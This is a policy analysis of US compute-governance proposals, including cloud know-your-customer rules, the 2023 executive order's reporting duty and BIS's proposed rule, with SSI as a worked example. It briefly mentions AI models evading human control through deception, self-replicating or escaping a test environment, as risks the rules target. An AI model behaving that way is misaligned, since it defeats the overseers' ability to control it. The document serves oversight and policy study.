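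Even an effective information barrier makes unusual training runs harder to recognize, because it has to exclude the researchers who train large models themselves and are best able to recognize such runs. A compliance team could count chip-hours without their help, but it might not understand what it was seeing if the customer was trying something new.

### Borrowing from banks

Heim and colleagues would apply their rules even to compute providers that belong to an AI company or have close links with one, because a company shouldn't be able to escape the rules by treating its own computing as internal. They expect the effect on competition to be small, since the rules would cover only the largest providers and customers. But the largest providers are also the most likely to invest in a developer or compete with one, so a narrow scheme would rely heavily on companies with conflicts of interest.

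Banks also have conflicts of interest, because they earn money from the customers they monitor. But a US bank must file a suspicious-activity report with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network when it suspects that a transaction involves crime. The bank may not tell the customer about the report, and the law protects it from lawsuits over the report. Large penalties for failing to comply help outweigh the business a bank might lose by complying. In 2024, TD Bank agreed to pay about $3 billion over failures in its anti-money-laundering controls, roughly seven times what a provider would earn from the 90-day run above.

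The comparison fits less well in other respects:

- A bank looks for signs of a crime. Training a large model is legal, so a provider would have no obvious test for what counts as suspicious.
- Financial firms file millions of these reports a year, and an individual customer may never learn that it was the subject of one. A frontier developer has only a few suppliers, so it could easily guess who had reported it.
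- A bank that reads a customer's transactions doesn't usually learn how to build a better product.

Legal protection would still help, because a provider's contract may require it to keep a customer's information confidential, and its lawyers might advise against a voluntary warning for that reason alone. The protection wouldn't prevent lost revenue or a fall in the value of the provider's shares in the customer. It would also need to be limited to warnings made in good faith, since a rival could otherwise make damaging accusations at no risk. US courts have disagreed about whether a bank must act in good faith to be protected, so a law for compute providers should probably state the requirement explicitly.

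Cloud companies already have some experience with mandatory reporting. Heim and colleagues point to laws that require compute providers to detect and report child sexual abuse material. That duty requires less judgment than reporting on training runs, because the material is illegal. Finding it also gives a provider no commercial advantage.

### Borrowing from auditors

US rules forbid an accounting firm to own shares in a company it audits. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also bars the firm from selling that company many other services. If cloud providers had to meet the same standard, Microsoft could not vouch for OpenAI, and Amazon and Google could not vouch for Anthropic, because they have invested in those developers.

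A developer would find it much harder to replace a supplier of tens of thousands of accelerators than an auditor with a conflict of interest, and it would have few neutral suppliers to turn to. Switching is also technically difficult. FTC staff note that OpenAI still appeared to be moving its software to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after the partnership began. Forcing investors to stop supplying developers would therefore be a drastic way to get more trustworthy usage records.

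Applying the independence rules to an outside firm that checks the provider's records would be more practical. The auditor could compare the provider's reported chip-hours with its invoices, power consumption and chip purchases. It could also interview staff and test whether the internal wall works. It wouldn't need to know what the customer's model can do or see its code.

Someone still has to choose and pay the auditor. Companies pay their own financial auditors, so even an auditor who owns no shares in a company has a reason to avoid upsetting it. A regulator could appoint the auditor and charge the provider for the work. But the auditor would need staff who understand large clusters, and many of those people have worked for the companies concerned or hope to.

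### A duty to pass on facts

The simplest answer to all these conflicts is to ask the provider for very little. A law could require the provider to report a training run when its estimated total operations pass a threshold. The report would give that estimate, the customer's identity, the number of chips used, and how long they were used. The provider wouldn't have to be impartial about its customer's safety, because a regulator would decide whether the run was a cause for concern. An auditor could check most of the reported facts against other records.

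If every provider had the same duty to report, a developer would also gain nothing by moving to a more discreet one, at least within the same country. Reports should go to a public body, not to other providers. Some proposals for detecting runs split between providers would let providers share reports with each other, which could give Google regular information about the developers that rent from Amazon.

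Even a short factual report leaves a provider some discretion, because its maximum estimate and its best estimate can fall on opposite sides of a threshold. A provider that preferred not to report a company it partly owned could choose the lower figure. To prevent this, the law would have to specify the formula or require a report whenever the higher figure crossed the threshold.

The duty would also not cover much of the information that makes an investor a valuable source. Nvidia had "rare access" to SSI's research before it invested, but a report of chips and hours would include nothing about that research. Asking investors to report whatever they learn about a model's dangers would again require judgment, and developers would probably respond by telling their investors less.

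A regulator can instead demand documents when it has a particular question, as both competition authorities did, and this can uncover things that companies have not volunteered. OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had no material influence over it, and later gave examples of how Microsoft had used its leverage. According to the CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision* on Google and Anthropic, the two companies set out some of their terms in a side letter first signed in October 2022. The CMA learned of the rights in it 18 months later, while it was investigating Amazon.

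Such inquiries are slow compared with AI development. The FTC study took about a year and the CMA's investigation of Microsoft took 15 months, while a developer with enough chips can finish a very large training run in three months.

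## Know-your-customer rules for cloud providers

A report about a training run is of little use unless the government knows whose run it is. US law has long required banks to verify their customers' identities under know-your-customer (KYC) rules. Researchers, legislators and at least one large cloud company have proposed a similar duty for businesses that rent out computing power. The US government came close to adopting one in January 2024, when the Commerce Department published a draft rule. But the draft dealt with foreign customers, so a US company like SSI could have rented any number of chips from Google without triggering a report.

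### Egan and Heim's scheme

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, set out an early and detailed version of the idea. They wanted partly to close a gap in US export controls, since a Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips could still rent them. But their scheme would depend on how much compute a customer uses, whatever its nationality. It would work roughly like this:

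1. The government, in consultation with industry, sets a threshold in total operations. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the amount used to train GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude 2, and reviewing the figure regularly.
2. The provider converts each customer's chip-hours into operations. It gets a warning when a customer reaches, say, 50 and then 80 percent of the threshold, so that it can finish its checks in time.
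3. The customer hands over proof of incorporation, its registered address, a tax number and the names of its directors. It also identifies its key personnel and its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately control the company or own at least 25 percent of it. The provider checks these details against government registries.
4. The customer explains in general terms what the compute is for. The provider then watches for large departures from the plan, such as a customer that said it would run a finished model but appears to be training one.
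5. The provider keeps records of the compute it supplied or refused above the threshold.
6. The provider reports customers that match a "high-risk" profile to the government.
7. A customer that reaches the threshold without passing the checks loses access. The government could also order a provider to stop serving a customer that broke the rules.

The warning signs suggested for step 6 include an entry on a sanctions list, strong links to a country of concern, an unclear source of funding, and a request for far more compute than today's leading models need. Only the last two are likely to apply to an American developer. If a US lab with known investors placed an ordinary frontier-sized order, its provider would have a file on it but would not automatically send that file to anyone under Egan and Heim's scheme.

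A law would also have to specify the period over which providers count compute toward the threshold, and whether inference counts, a question Egan and Heim mostly left aside. They note that developing a model may take two to four times as much compute as the final training run because of the experiments along the way, so a customer could cross the threshold well before any one of its models did. In less than five months, a chatbot service running on 5,000 H100s at 34 percent utilization would use as much compute as Epoch AI estimates went into training GPT-4, without training anything.

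### What the scheme takes from banking

US banks must verify their customers, find out who owns them, look more closely at risky ones, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity. Egan and Heim would apply nearly all of these duties to cloud providers. In the early years of the Bank Secrecy Act, regulators did not enforce its reporting requirements and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, as did customers' efforts to avoid being reported. Egan and Heim draw on this history to argue for substantial penalties for providers that deliberately ignore the rules. They also suggest rewards for employees who report violations.

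In 2023, Egan and Heim expected a new federal requirement to make shell companies less useful, because companies registered in the US would have to tell the Treasury who controlled them. The requirement took effect in January 2024, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted US companies from it. A cloud provider that wants to know who is behind an unfamiliar American customer now has to rely more on the customer's own documents or pay for an investigation.

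### The rule Commerce proposed

The US government first sought know-your-customer rules for cloud providers in response to hacking. Foreign attackers were renting American servers, using them to break into other systems, and moving to new ones before investigators could get a court order. On January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. Commerce asked for comments that September and received 21, but it still had not proposed a rule when President Biden issued his executive order on AI in October 2023.

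Biden's order extended this unfinished project to AI training. Section 4.2(c) of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) directed Commerce to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to report any foreign person who used their services to train a large model "with potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". Section 4.2(d) extended the identity checks to foreign resellers, which rent American cloud capacity and rent it out again. Section 4.2(a) separately required developers to report on their own models.

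The Department of Commerce put both orders into one draft rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce agency in charge, announced in *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024) that the public had until April 29, 2024 to comment.

Commerce's draft rule defines a cloud service as almost any product that gives customers processing, storage or networking on which to run their own software. This includes free trials and bare-metal machines, and the identity checks have no minimum size. A US person is a citizen, a permanent resident, a company organized under US law (including its foreign branches) or anyone located in the United States, and everyone else is foreign. The duties apply to US providers and their US resellers, but Commerce chose to exclude providers' foreign subsidiaries.

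**Identity checks.** Each provider would write its own customer identification program and collect customers' names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, phone numbers and the IP addresses used to manage the account. It would also determine whether the customer and its beneficial owners were US persons. If any were foreign, the provider would have to verify their identity, using methods it chose, well enough to form a "reasonable belief" that it knew who they were. Commerce decided against requiring national identification numbers because it thought this would be too burdensome. The provider would need a procedure for refusing, restricting or closing accounts it could not verify, and would keep its records for at least two years after the account closed or was last used.

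**Deadlines.** The full text of the draft is in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies. It sets the following timetable:

| Duty | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Report a foreign customer's large training run | 15 days after the transaction, or after the provider learns of it |
| Report a run through a foreign reseller | 15 days for the reseller to tell the provider; the provider tells Commerce within 30 days of the transaction |
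| Answer Commerce's follow-up questions | 15 days |
| Correct a report that was wrong when filed | 15 days after the provider learns of the error |
| Hand over the written identification program | 10 days after a request |
| Certify that the program is up to date | Every year |

A training report would give the customer's identity and payment details, the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, and the type of accelerator. It would also describe how the model's weights were protected and list any serious breaches in the past four years. In one of the draft's examples, signing an agreement is a reportable transaction, so Commerce might learn of a run before it began. Commerce would get much less warning if reporting were required only once a customer had passed the threshold.

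The duty to report depends on "knowledge", which in this draft includes being aware that something is highly probable and deliberately avoiding the facts. A provider therefore could not safely ignore its own usage data to protect a valuable customer. In another example, a US provider pays for part of its stake in a foreign developer with cloud credits. It must report the deal if it has reason to believe the developer will use the credits to train a covered model.

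**Penalties.** The maximum civil penalty would be $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For the $430 million run on 38,000 H100s in the earlier example, the maximum would be about $860 million. Willful violations could bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

Commerce could also have banned or restricted accounts held by particular foreign persons, or by people in particular countries, if it linked them to malicious cyber activity. Providers would have had at least 180 days to comply with such an order, which is a long time given how quickly attackers switch servers.

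### A gap in the training threshold

The draft left the technical definition of a reportable model to later notices. Until Commerce decided otherwise, Biden's order defined such a model as one that required more than 10^26 operations and was trained on a cluster that sat in a single data center and had a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations a second.

Because both conditions had to hold, a foreign customer could have avoided a report by using a smaller cluster. The same 38,000 H100s could pass 10^26 operations in 90 days, but their combined peak is below 10^20 operations a second even with 8-bit numbers, so the run would have met the first condition but not the second. A customer that spread a larger run over two data centers might have avoided a report in the same way. Commerce could have fixed this in its own definition, and the draft allowed it to add other "technical parameters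 of concern".

### What became of the rule

Commerce never put the rule into force. AGORA still listed it as proposed in March 2025, more than a year after its publication. In 2026, CNAS found that no binding rule required US cloud providers to verify their customers' identities.

On January 20, 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order, including its instructions on training reports and foreign resellers. He left his own 2021 order in place, so Commerce could probably still finish the draft's identity checks for foreign customers, which would help it trace hackers. But it would need some other authority to require the training reports.

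### Why SSI would have fallen outside

SSI describes itself as an American company with offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. Under the draft, a company organized under US law would have counted as a US person, even when working through a foreign branch. A separate Israeli subsidiary that rented chips in its own name would have counted as foreign, so its provider would have had to report any large enough training run. The draft would also have required Google to verify the identity of any foreign beneficial owner of SSI, but this would not have triggered a report on SSI's training. SSI has not published a list of its owners.

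Suppose a French startup and SSI had each rented the same number of chips in the same Google data center and trained a model that met both conditions. Google would have had to report the French startup within 15 days but would not have had to report anything about SSI. That distinction makes sense for a rule against foreign hackers, but a developer's nationality has little to do with whether its model might escape a test environment or help someone build a weapon.

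The restriction also has a legal cause. For these provisions, both orders relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president respond to threats that come wholly or largely from abroad. Egan and Heim suggested that Commerce could build their scheme on the 2021 order, or the president could issue a new one if that order was too narrow. A new order under the same act would probably not be enough to cover American customers renting from American providers, and the government would need another law.

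### Proposals that cover domestic customers

Microsoft called for KYC rules in its 2023 report *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, which Egan and Heim cite as a sign of goodwill in the industry. Microsoft's proposal differed somewhat from theirs. In sensitive settings, the company that dealt directly with a customer, whether the developer, an application provider or the cloud operator, would have to know who was using a powerful model. This would mainly be a check on users of finished models, and would do less to reveal a developer that trains a model and keeps it secret.

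In April 2024, four US senators (Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King) proposed a framework that was closer to Egan and Heim's. Under it, companies that sold or rented out large amounts of AI hardware would vet their customers, particularly foreign ones, and report large purchases or heavy use to a federal oversight body. The framework could therefore have covered Nvidia's deal with SSI whether SSI bought the hardware or rented it.

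California came closest to a binding domestic rule. The legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and although most of the bill concerned developers, one section applied to anyone who operated a large computing cluster. When a customer used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to:

- record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose;
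- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model;
- repeat the assessment before each further use on that scale;
- keep records for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request;
- be able to shut down promptly any resources the customer was using to train or run models.

A covered model was at first one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The section covered American and foreign customers alike, so it could have applied to SSI's suppliers. But the state would not have learned about a run as it happened, because the attorney general would first have had to know enough to ask. The section also used the cluster threshold from Biden's order, 10^20 operations a second, so the operator of a 38,000-chip cluster would have had no duties under it.

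Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly that it singled out models by their size and cost, which he thought could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which places duties on developers and has no counterpart to the section on cluster operators.

More recent technical work tends to assume that cloud providers verify their customers' identities. Seferis and Fist's procedure for detecting split training runs depends on these checks, because without them nobody can tell that two accounts belong to the same company. In Congress, the debate about rented chips has focused on foreign access, an export-control issue.

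### Objections, and how far a high threshold answers them

Most companies and groups that commented on the Department of Commerce's early plans expected substantial costs. Commerce estimated that designing an identification program would cost $9,440 in a manager's time and that checking each new account would cost about $39. It assumed that each provider would open 100 to 1,000 accounts a year that needed checking, which seems far too low for the largest clouds. At $39 each, checking a million new accounts a year would cost a provider $39 million. Commerce was also unsure how many firms the rule would affect, and estimated between 25 and 1,837. The upper figure includes every US telecommunications reseller, though Commerce did not expect the rule to affect most of them.

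Some commenters worried about privacy and wanted any rule to be consistent with European and Californian data protection law. Others hoped the rule would give police easier access to data that European law had made inaccessible. Egan and Heim's list is more intrusive for the individuals on it, because it includes home addresses, dates of birth and government identification numbers, but it would cover far fewer people. Egan and Heim also want providers to rely on billing data and general usage patterns, without looking at a customer's code.

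Another concern was **lost foreign business**. Customers who disliked the checks, or feared that Commerce might suddenly restrict their accounts, could move to a provider outside the United States. Egan and Heim accept that a US-only scheme would carry this risk and could weaken the US position over time. They want the United States to persuade countries with many data centers to adopt similar rules, and see control over chip exports as a way to pressure those that refuse.

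The last objection, which some commenters raised with Commerce, is that malicious actors are savvy enough to avoid identity verification. That is probably true of a hacker who can rent one server for a weekend with a stolen credit card, but it is much less convincing for someone who needs tens of thousands of connected chips for three months. An order of that size normally involves negotiations with a sales team, and Egan and Heim point out that the provider may already investigate the customer to make sure it can pay.

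Their general answer is to apply the checks only at frontier scale. They expect most customers to fall far below or well above the threshold. Epoch AI's count of 33 publicly disclosed models above 10^25 operations suggests that even a fairly low threshold would affect only a few dozen developers. Investigating 50 customers at $100,000 each would cost $5 million, or about one day's rent for the 38,000-chip cluster.

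This answers most of the objections to Egan and Heim's scheme but few of the objections to Commerce's draft, which required identity checks for a foreign student's free trial as well as for a frontier lab. Commerce could not have solved this by adding a threshold, because the hackers it was looking for use very little compute. A high threshold would also miss smaller models, and Egan and Heim acknowledge that some of these already raise concerns about chemical weapons and cyberattacks. They suggest a tiered system, with light checks for all cloud customers and thorough ones at frontier scale.

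### What the checks add when the customer is famous

Google already knows who SSI is without seeing a certificate of incorporation, so verifying the name of a lab like this achieves very little by itself.

Ownership checks could still matter if a well-known lab rented chips through an affiliate. To keep a project quiet, a developer might set up a new company with an unfamiliar name or have a partner sign the contract. If the provider had to record who controlled each customer, an investigator could add the affiliate's chips to its parent's. The checks could also matter for new research companies, since a startup with a few billion dollars can reach frontier scale before many officials have heard of it.

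For SSI, most of the value would come from the records and reports that the law attached to the identity check. If Commerce's training report had applied to domestic customers, whoever hosts SSI's new Nvidia systems would have had 15 days to report a large enough run to the government, including an estimate of its size, the planned dates and the type of chip. None of these details are public for any SSI training run, and the host could compare the size estimate with its own billing data.

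Other parts of the report would depend more on what the customer said. A host does not normally know how a customer protects its weights or whether anyone has stolen them, so it would have to ask SSI and pass on the answer. The estimate of total operations would also start from the customer's plan. The draft required a correction if a report was wrong when the provider filed it, but didn't clearly require an update if the customer later decided to train for twice as long. Commerce could have followed up, but only if it suspected that the plan had changed. A domestic version would be more useful if it required a second report at the end of the run, with the number of operations the provider had measured.

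## The duty to report large training runs in the 2023 executive order

Unlike the draft rule on foreign cloud customers, section 4.2(a) of Executive Order 14110 could have applied to SSI directly. Biden signed the order on October 30, 2023. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require developers to report on their largest models, and owners of very large computing clusters to report on those clusters.

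### What developers and cluster owners had to report

The developers' duty applied to "dual-use foundation models", which the order defined as models that had at least tens of billions of parameters, learned from broad data (generally without human labels) and were useful in a wide range of contexts. They also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that seriously threatened security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards meant to stop users from exploiting these abilities.

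A company developing such a model had to keep the government informed about:

- its current and planned training, including the physical and cybersecurity protections around the training process;
- who owned the model's weights, who possessed them, and how they were protected;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behavior, and what the company had done to meet its safety objectives.

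The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance on red-team testing. Until it did, developers had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, on using software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and on self-replication. But section 4.2(a) did not require developers to run such tests, so one that had never checked whether its model could copy itself to another machine would have had no result to report on self-replication.

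Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. The order did not require them to report what the cluster was used for.

Section 4.2(b) required Commerce to define which models and clusters had to be reported, and to keep the definitions up to date. Until it did, the duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins. A university laboratory might have reached the lower threshold, since about 38 H100s could perform 10^23 operations in 90 days at 34 percent utilization. The duty also covered any cluster that sat in a single data center, had network links faster than 100 gigabits a second and had a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations a second.

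### Why release did not matter

The duty fell on companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" a covered model. Section 4.2(a) does not mention release, sale or users, so a lab that trained a model and never released it would have owed the government the same information as a lab preparing a launch. Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023) described the duty as applying to developers of powerful systems "not yet on the market".

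The order covered planned activities, so the duty to report could begin before training did. It was unclear how long before, because the order did not explain how a company demonstrates an intent. SSI had announced that it would build only superintelligence, which sounds like intent in the ordinary sense. But the interim threshold covered a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and a company could have argued from the past tense that it owed nothing until its run had passed that number. Commerce would probably have rejected that reading, because it would have made the words about planned training nearly pointless.

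### The Defense Production Act and the fight over it

Biden based the duty on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. As Lawfare explains, he used Title VII, which contains the act's powers to gather information, rather than Title I, its main power to compel companies. Title VII lets the president require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony where this helps to administer the act. It expressly allows studies of whether American industry can support the country's defense. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already uses this power to survey industries, and recently surveyed semiconductor makers.

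When BIS proposed a detailed rule in the Federal Register (2024), it explained why the law should apply to AI. Makers of military equipment, signals intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already use AI, and BIS argued that they would need the most capable models to keep up with foreign competitors. BIS said the government therefore needed to know which American companies were building such models and how reliable and secure the models were, since the military can't use an unpredictable model where an error might kill somebody. The government also needed to prepare for enemies who might use similar models to develop weapons.

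Opponents began attacking this use of the law within weeks. In December 2023, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called it inconsistent because Biden had not used the same powers to speed up environmental permits for chip production. AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024), which carries a Politico report, describes a campaign by technology lobbyists, Republican lawmakers and conservative activists just before the order's first major deadlines.

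At a House hearing in March 2024, the policy analyst Neil Chilson (2024) testified that the president could regulate the government's own use of AI but had gone far beyond that. He also warned that the government would be able to surveil a whole industry for risks unrelated to production, according to The Washington Times (2024). According to a U.S. House of Representatives transcript, a South Carolina member asked what test results had to do with defense production and added that AI, unlike a war, was not going to end, so the new powers had no natural expiry date. Twenty state attorneys general had made a similar complaint to the Commerce Secretary about legal authority. Biden's allies in Congress replied that he was right to act while lawmakers failed to.

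The objection that the country was not at war is fairly weak against Title VII, because the passage BIS relied on doesn't require an emergency and the bureau surveys industries in peacetime. The objection about purpose is stronger. A permanent duty to hand over test results on biological weapons looks more like safety regulation than an industrial study, such as a count of the companies that can build a product. BIS's argument about reliability partly answers this objection for a developer that might sell to the military. The argument is weaker for a company like SSI, which sells nothing, and the government would have had to rely on the danger of theft or misuse in that case.

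Some supporters of the duty seem to have recognized that its legal basis was uncertain. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, backed the proposed rule in its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) but urged Congress to authorize it explicitly. No court appears to have ruled on whether existing law authorizes the duty.

### The rule BIS proposed

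BIS first used its authority on January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline, by sending a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning covered models. In September it proposed a permanent system in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), which calls the earlier survey a pilot. The public had until October 11 to comment.

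The proposed rule applied to US persons, whom it defined as the draft on cloud customers did. The law firm Steptoe noticed that the draft didn't mention foreign subsidiaries, which suggests they fell outside it. SSI itself would have been covered wherever it trained, but a separate Israeli subsidiary might not have been.

A company had to notify BIS if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquiring or developing a large enough computing cluster, or if it planned to do either within six months. Notices were due by email on January 15, April 15, July 15 and October 15. BIS would reply with questions, and the company had 30 days to answer them. If BIS found an answer incomplete, the company had 14 days to correct it, and it had 7 days to answer any request for clarification. A company with nothing further to report had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row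 before it could stop filing.

The questions had to cover the three subjects in the order. BIS added a fourth subject, any other information about the safety and reliability of these models, or about activities or risks that raised national security concerns. This would have let BIS ask about almost anything, including how a lab was using an unreleased model internally.

BIS also proposed changes to the thresholds:

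| | Interim threshold in the order | BIS's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| General models | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations | A training run of more than 10^26 operations |
| Biological models | More than 10^23 operations | The same, through a separate survey |
| Cluster's peak speed | 10^20 operations a second | More than 10^20 operations a second, "without sparsity" |
| Cluster's network | Over 100 gigabits a second | Over 300 gigabits a second |
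| Cluster's location | A single data center | Not specified |

The higher network threshold would probably have made little difference to new frontier clusters, because Nvidia's H100 systems typically use links of 400 gigabits a second, up from 200 in the previous generation. Dropping the single-data-center requirement could have mattered more, because it would have closed the loophole for clusters spread over several buildings.

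Chip makers often advertise a peak speed that assumes "sparsity", a technique that lets a chip skip calculations involving zeros. Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order*, a law firm's note on the original order, gives an H100 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which is the figure with sparsity. At that speed, about 51,000 H100s would make a reportable cluster. Without sparsity, it would take 101,000. However, the proposal did not specify a number format, and with 8-bit numbers it would take about 51,000 even without sparsity.

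The change from counting operations per model to counting them per training run could have let some large models go unreported. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and another 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The total of 1.2 × 10^26 is over the order's threshold. BIS defined a training run as "any process by which an AI model learns from data", which includes both stages, but did not settle whether the two stages make one run or two. If they were two runs, the developer would not have had to report either.

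### What companies and advocates told BIS

**Burden.** BIS expected the rule to affect at most 15 companies, all large and well funded, and to take them a combined 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each (83 a quarter). Three business groups told BIS that this estimate was too low. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) listed the staff who would have to contribute, including the people running the clusters and red-team tests, forecasters and lawyers. The Chamber wanted one report a year. Two technology trade associations would have accepted two, according to CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) and SIIA's *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024). CCIA also wanted 60 days to answer questions.

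The groups were probably right about the hours, but the cost would still have been small. If the work took ten times as long as BIS thought and cost $200 an hour, each company would spend about $670,000 a year on reporting, compared with $430 million for the 90-day run on 38,000 H100s in earlier examples. Their request for fewer reports was more of a problem. If companies filed every six months and each notice covered the next six months, BIS could still hear of every planned run in advance, but annual notices with the same look-ahead would leave half of each year uncovered.

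Several complaints were about clarity. The Chamber asked whether a company would have to keep reporting a cluster it had already reported. CCIA found the definition of a training run unclear and wanted a list of exempt activities. Both CCIA and SIIA asked BIS to adopt a common method of counting operations, and pointed to principles from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers.

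Foreign spies would very much want a file describing every frontier lab's plans, security measures and test results. BIS promised to keep the information confidential under the Defense Production Act, but it proposed to collect notices through an ordinary email address. SIIA pointed out that encrypting an attachment and emailing the password separately doesn't help if an intruder can read the inbox. The Center for AI Policy suggested an encrypted file-sharing platform. The business groups also wanted an explicit exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records.

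In a comment from its technical governance team, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute agreed that some of the material would need as much protection as weapons designs (MIRI, 2024). It proposed separate tiers of confidentiality, so that officials could share test results with other agencies while restricting access to the details of training methods more tightly. But it warned BIS not to collect too little information just because the information was sensitive.

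**Thresholds.** The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, called compute a poor measure of risk and wanted BIS to set thresholds by performance. The criticism is fair for models that reach high performance with little compute. But nobody can measure a model's performance before training it, so a performance threshold could not give BIS notice of a planned run. The think tank also worried that it may be unclear who owns or possesses the weights in open-source projects. MIRI agreed that compute was an imperfect measure but thought it was the best one available. It expected that BIS would have to lower the threshold as training became more efficient.

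Other critics wanted no rule at all. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a conservative group, asked BIS to withdraw the proposal, which it called an abuse of emergency powers.

### One quarter at a company like SSI

Suppose BIS had put the rule into force unchanged. An American lab that has no products and rents all its chips from a cloud provider plans to train a model on 45,000 H100s for 90 days from June 1. At 34 percent utilization, the run will take about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so the lab has to report it. In the table below, the dates on which BIS writes to the lab are invented, because the proposal set no deadlines for the bureau.

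| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 15 | The lab emails BIS to say that it plans a run above 10^26 operations before October 15 |
| May 1 | BIS sends its questions |
| May 31 | The lab's answers are due |
| June 1 | Training begins |
| June 10 | BIS tells the lab that its answer about protecting the weights is incomplete |
| June 24 | The corrected answer is due |
| July 1 | BIS asks the lab to clarify another answer |
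| July 8 | The clarification is due, unless BIS grants more time |
| July 15 | The next notice is due, covering plans up to January 15 |

The April notice could be very short, because Steptoe read the proposal as allowing a fairly general notice in no set format, with the detail to follow in the answers. BIS would still have learned in April that the run was coming. The public has never known that much about any training run at SSI.

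In May, BIS could ask where the lab would train, on how many chips and for how long. It could also ask who would hold the finished weights and who could access them. Comments on the rule suggest the questions might have gone further. MIRI wanted BIS to ask about new training methods, sudden gains in efficiency, the lab's own forecasts of its models' capabilities, and who had the authority to shut a project down. SIIA's remarks suggest that the January survey had already touched on general benchmarks, pauses in development and the role of outside evaluators.

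The lab could not yet have any test results for the new model, because training would not end until August 30. For a model that nobody outside the lab can use, those results matter more than anything in the April notice, but the proposal was unclear about whether the lab would have to report them. Its introduction described quarterly reports of any additions or changes to earlier information, which would include new test results. The text of the rule required only a notice of large runs and clusters, and BIS's questions followed from that notice. If the lab finished its tests in November and had no further runs planned, it could arguably send a one-line statement in January that it had no "applicable activities", and BIS would have no fixed occasion to ask what the tests had found.

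### What BIS could not check or stop

Whether the lab has to file a notice depends on its own forecast. If it had expected 28 percent utilization instead of 34, the same chips would have given 9.7 × 10^25 operations, and it would have had nothing to file in April. The lab might underestimate utilization in good faith, and BIS would have had no report from the provider to check the forecast against, because 45,000 H100s fall below the cluster threshold and the draft rule on cloud customers didn't cover an American lab.

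The proposal did not describe any way of checking what companies reported. The Defense Production Act would have allowed BIS to inspect premises and question people under oath, but the bureau planned only to send questions. Under the act, a willful failure to report carries a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The prison term might worry an executive, but the fine is trivial beside the cost of a frontier run. By contrast, under the draft rule on foreign customers, a provider could have owed a penalty of twice the value of the transaction.

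*Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, proposed a national registry of large collections of chips. Chip makers would report big sales, and cloud providers would report the chips in their data centers. BIS could then have compared a developer's account with those of its suppliers. MIRI wanted cluster operators to identify customers who used large amounts of compute, even below the threshold. That would have covered the provider in the example only if BIS had also lowered the threshold for clusters.

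Chip records can't show whether a company has described its test results fairly. Chaudhry wanted BIS to receive the raw data from red-team tests, including odd results that a summary might leave out, along with the testers' qualifications and conflicts of interest. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, proposed an anonymous channel for employees to tell BIS that their company's report was misleading, as well as quarterly interviews with staff from different teams. A company's formal report is unlikely to contain something its leaders haven't understood, but such interviews might have revealed what OpenAI's leaders missed before the Hugging Face incident in 2026.

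Under a quarterly schedule, a company could also start a large run and pass the reporting threshold before declaring it. A company with 101,000 H100s could decide on April 16 to start training and pass 10^26 operations by May 20, but its next notice wouldn't be due until July 15. Even if BIS sent questions that day, the answers might not arrive until August 14, nearly three months after the run had reached the threshold. MIRI pointed out that this delay could tempt a lab to start a risky run just after filing, and recommended a separate report within about a week of any such change of plan. IAPS, another AI policy institute, raised the same concern about sudden breakthroughs in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*. Palisade Research proposed giving companies five days to report a major gain in capability with immediate implications for national defense.

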